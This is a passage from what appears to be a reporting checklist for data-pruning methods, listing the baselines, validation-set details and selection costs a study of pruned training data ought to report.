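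- the same accuracies for a model trained on all the data, on a random subset, and on a random subset with the same class counts as the pruned one
- the source and size of any validation set, and any group labels that the method used
- the time and energy spent on selection, and the accuracy from training on all the data for the same total time
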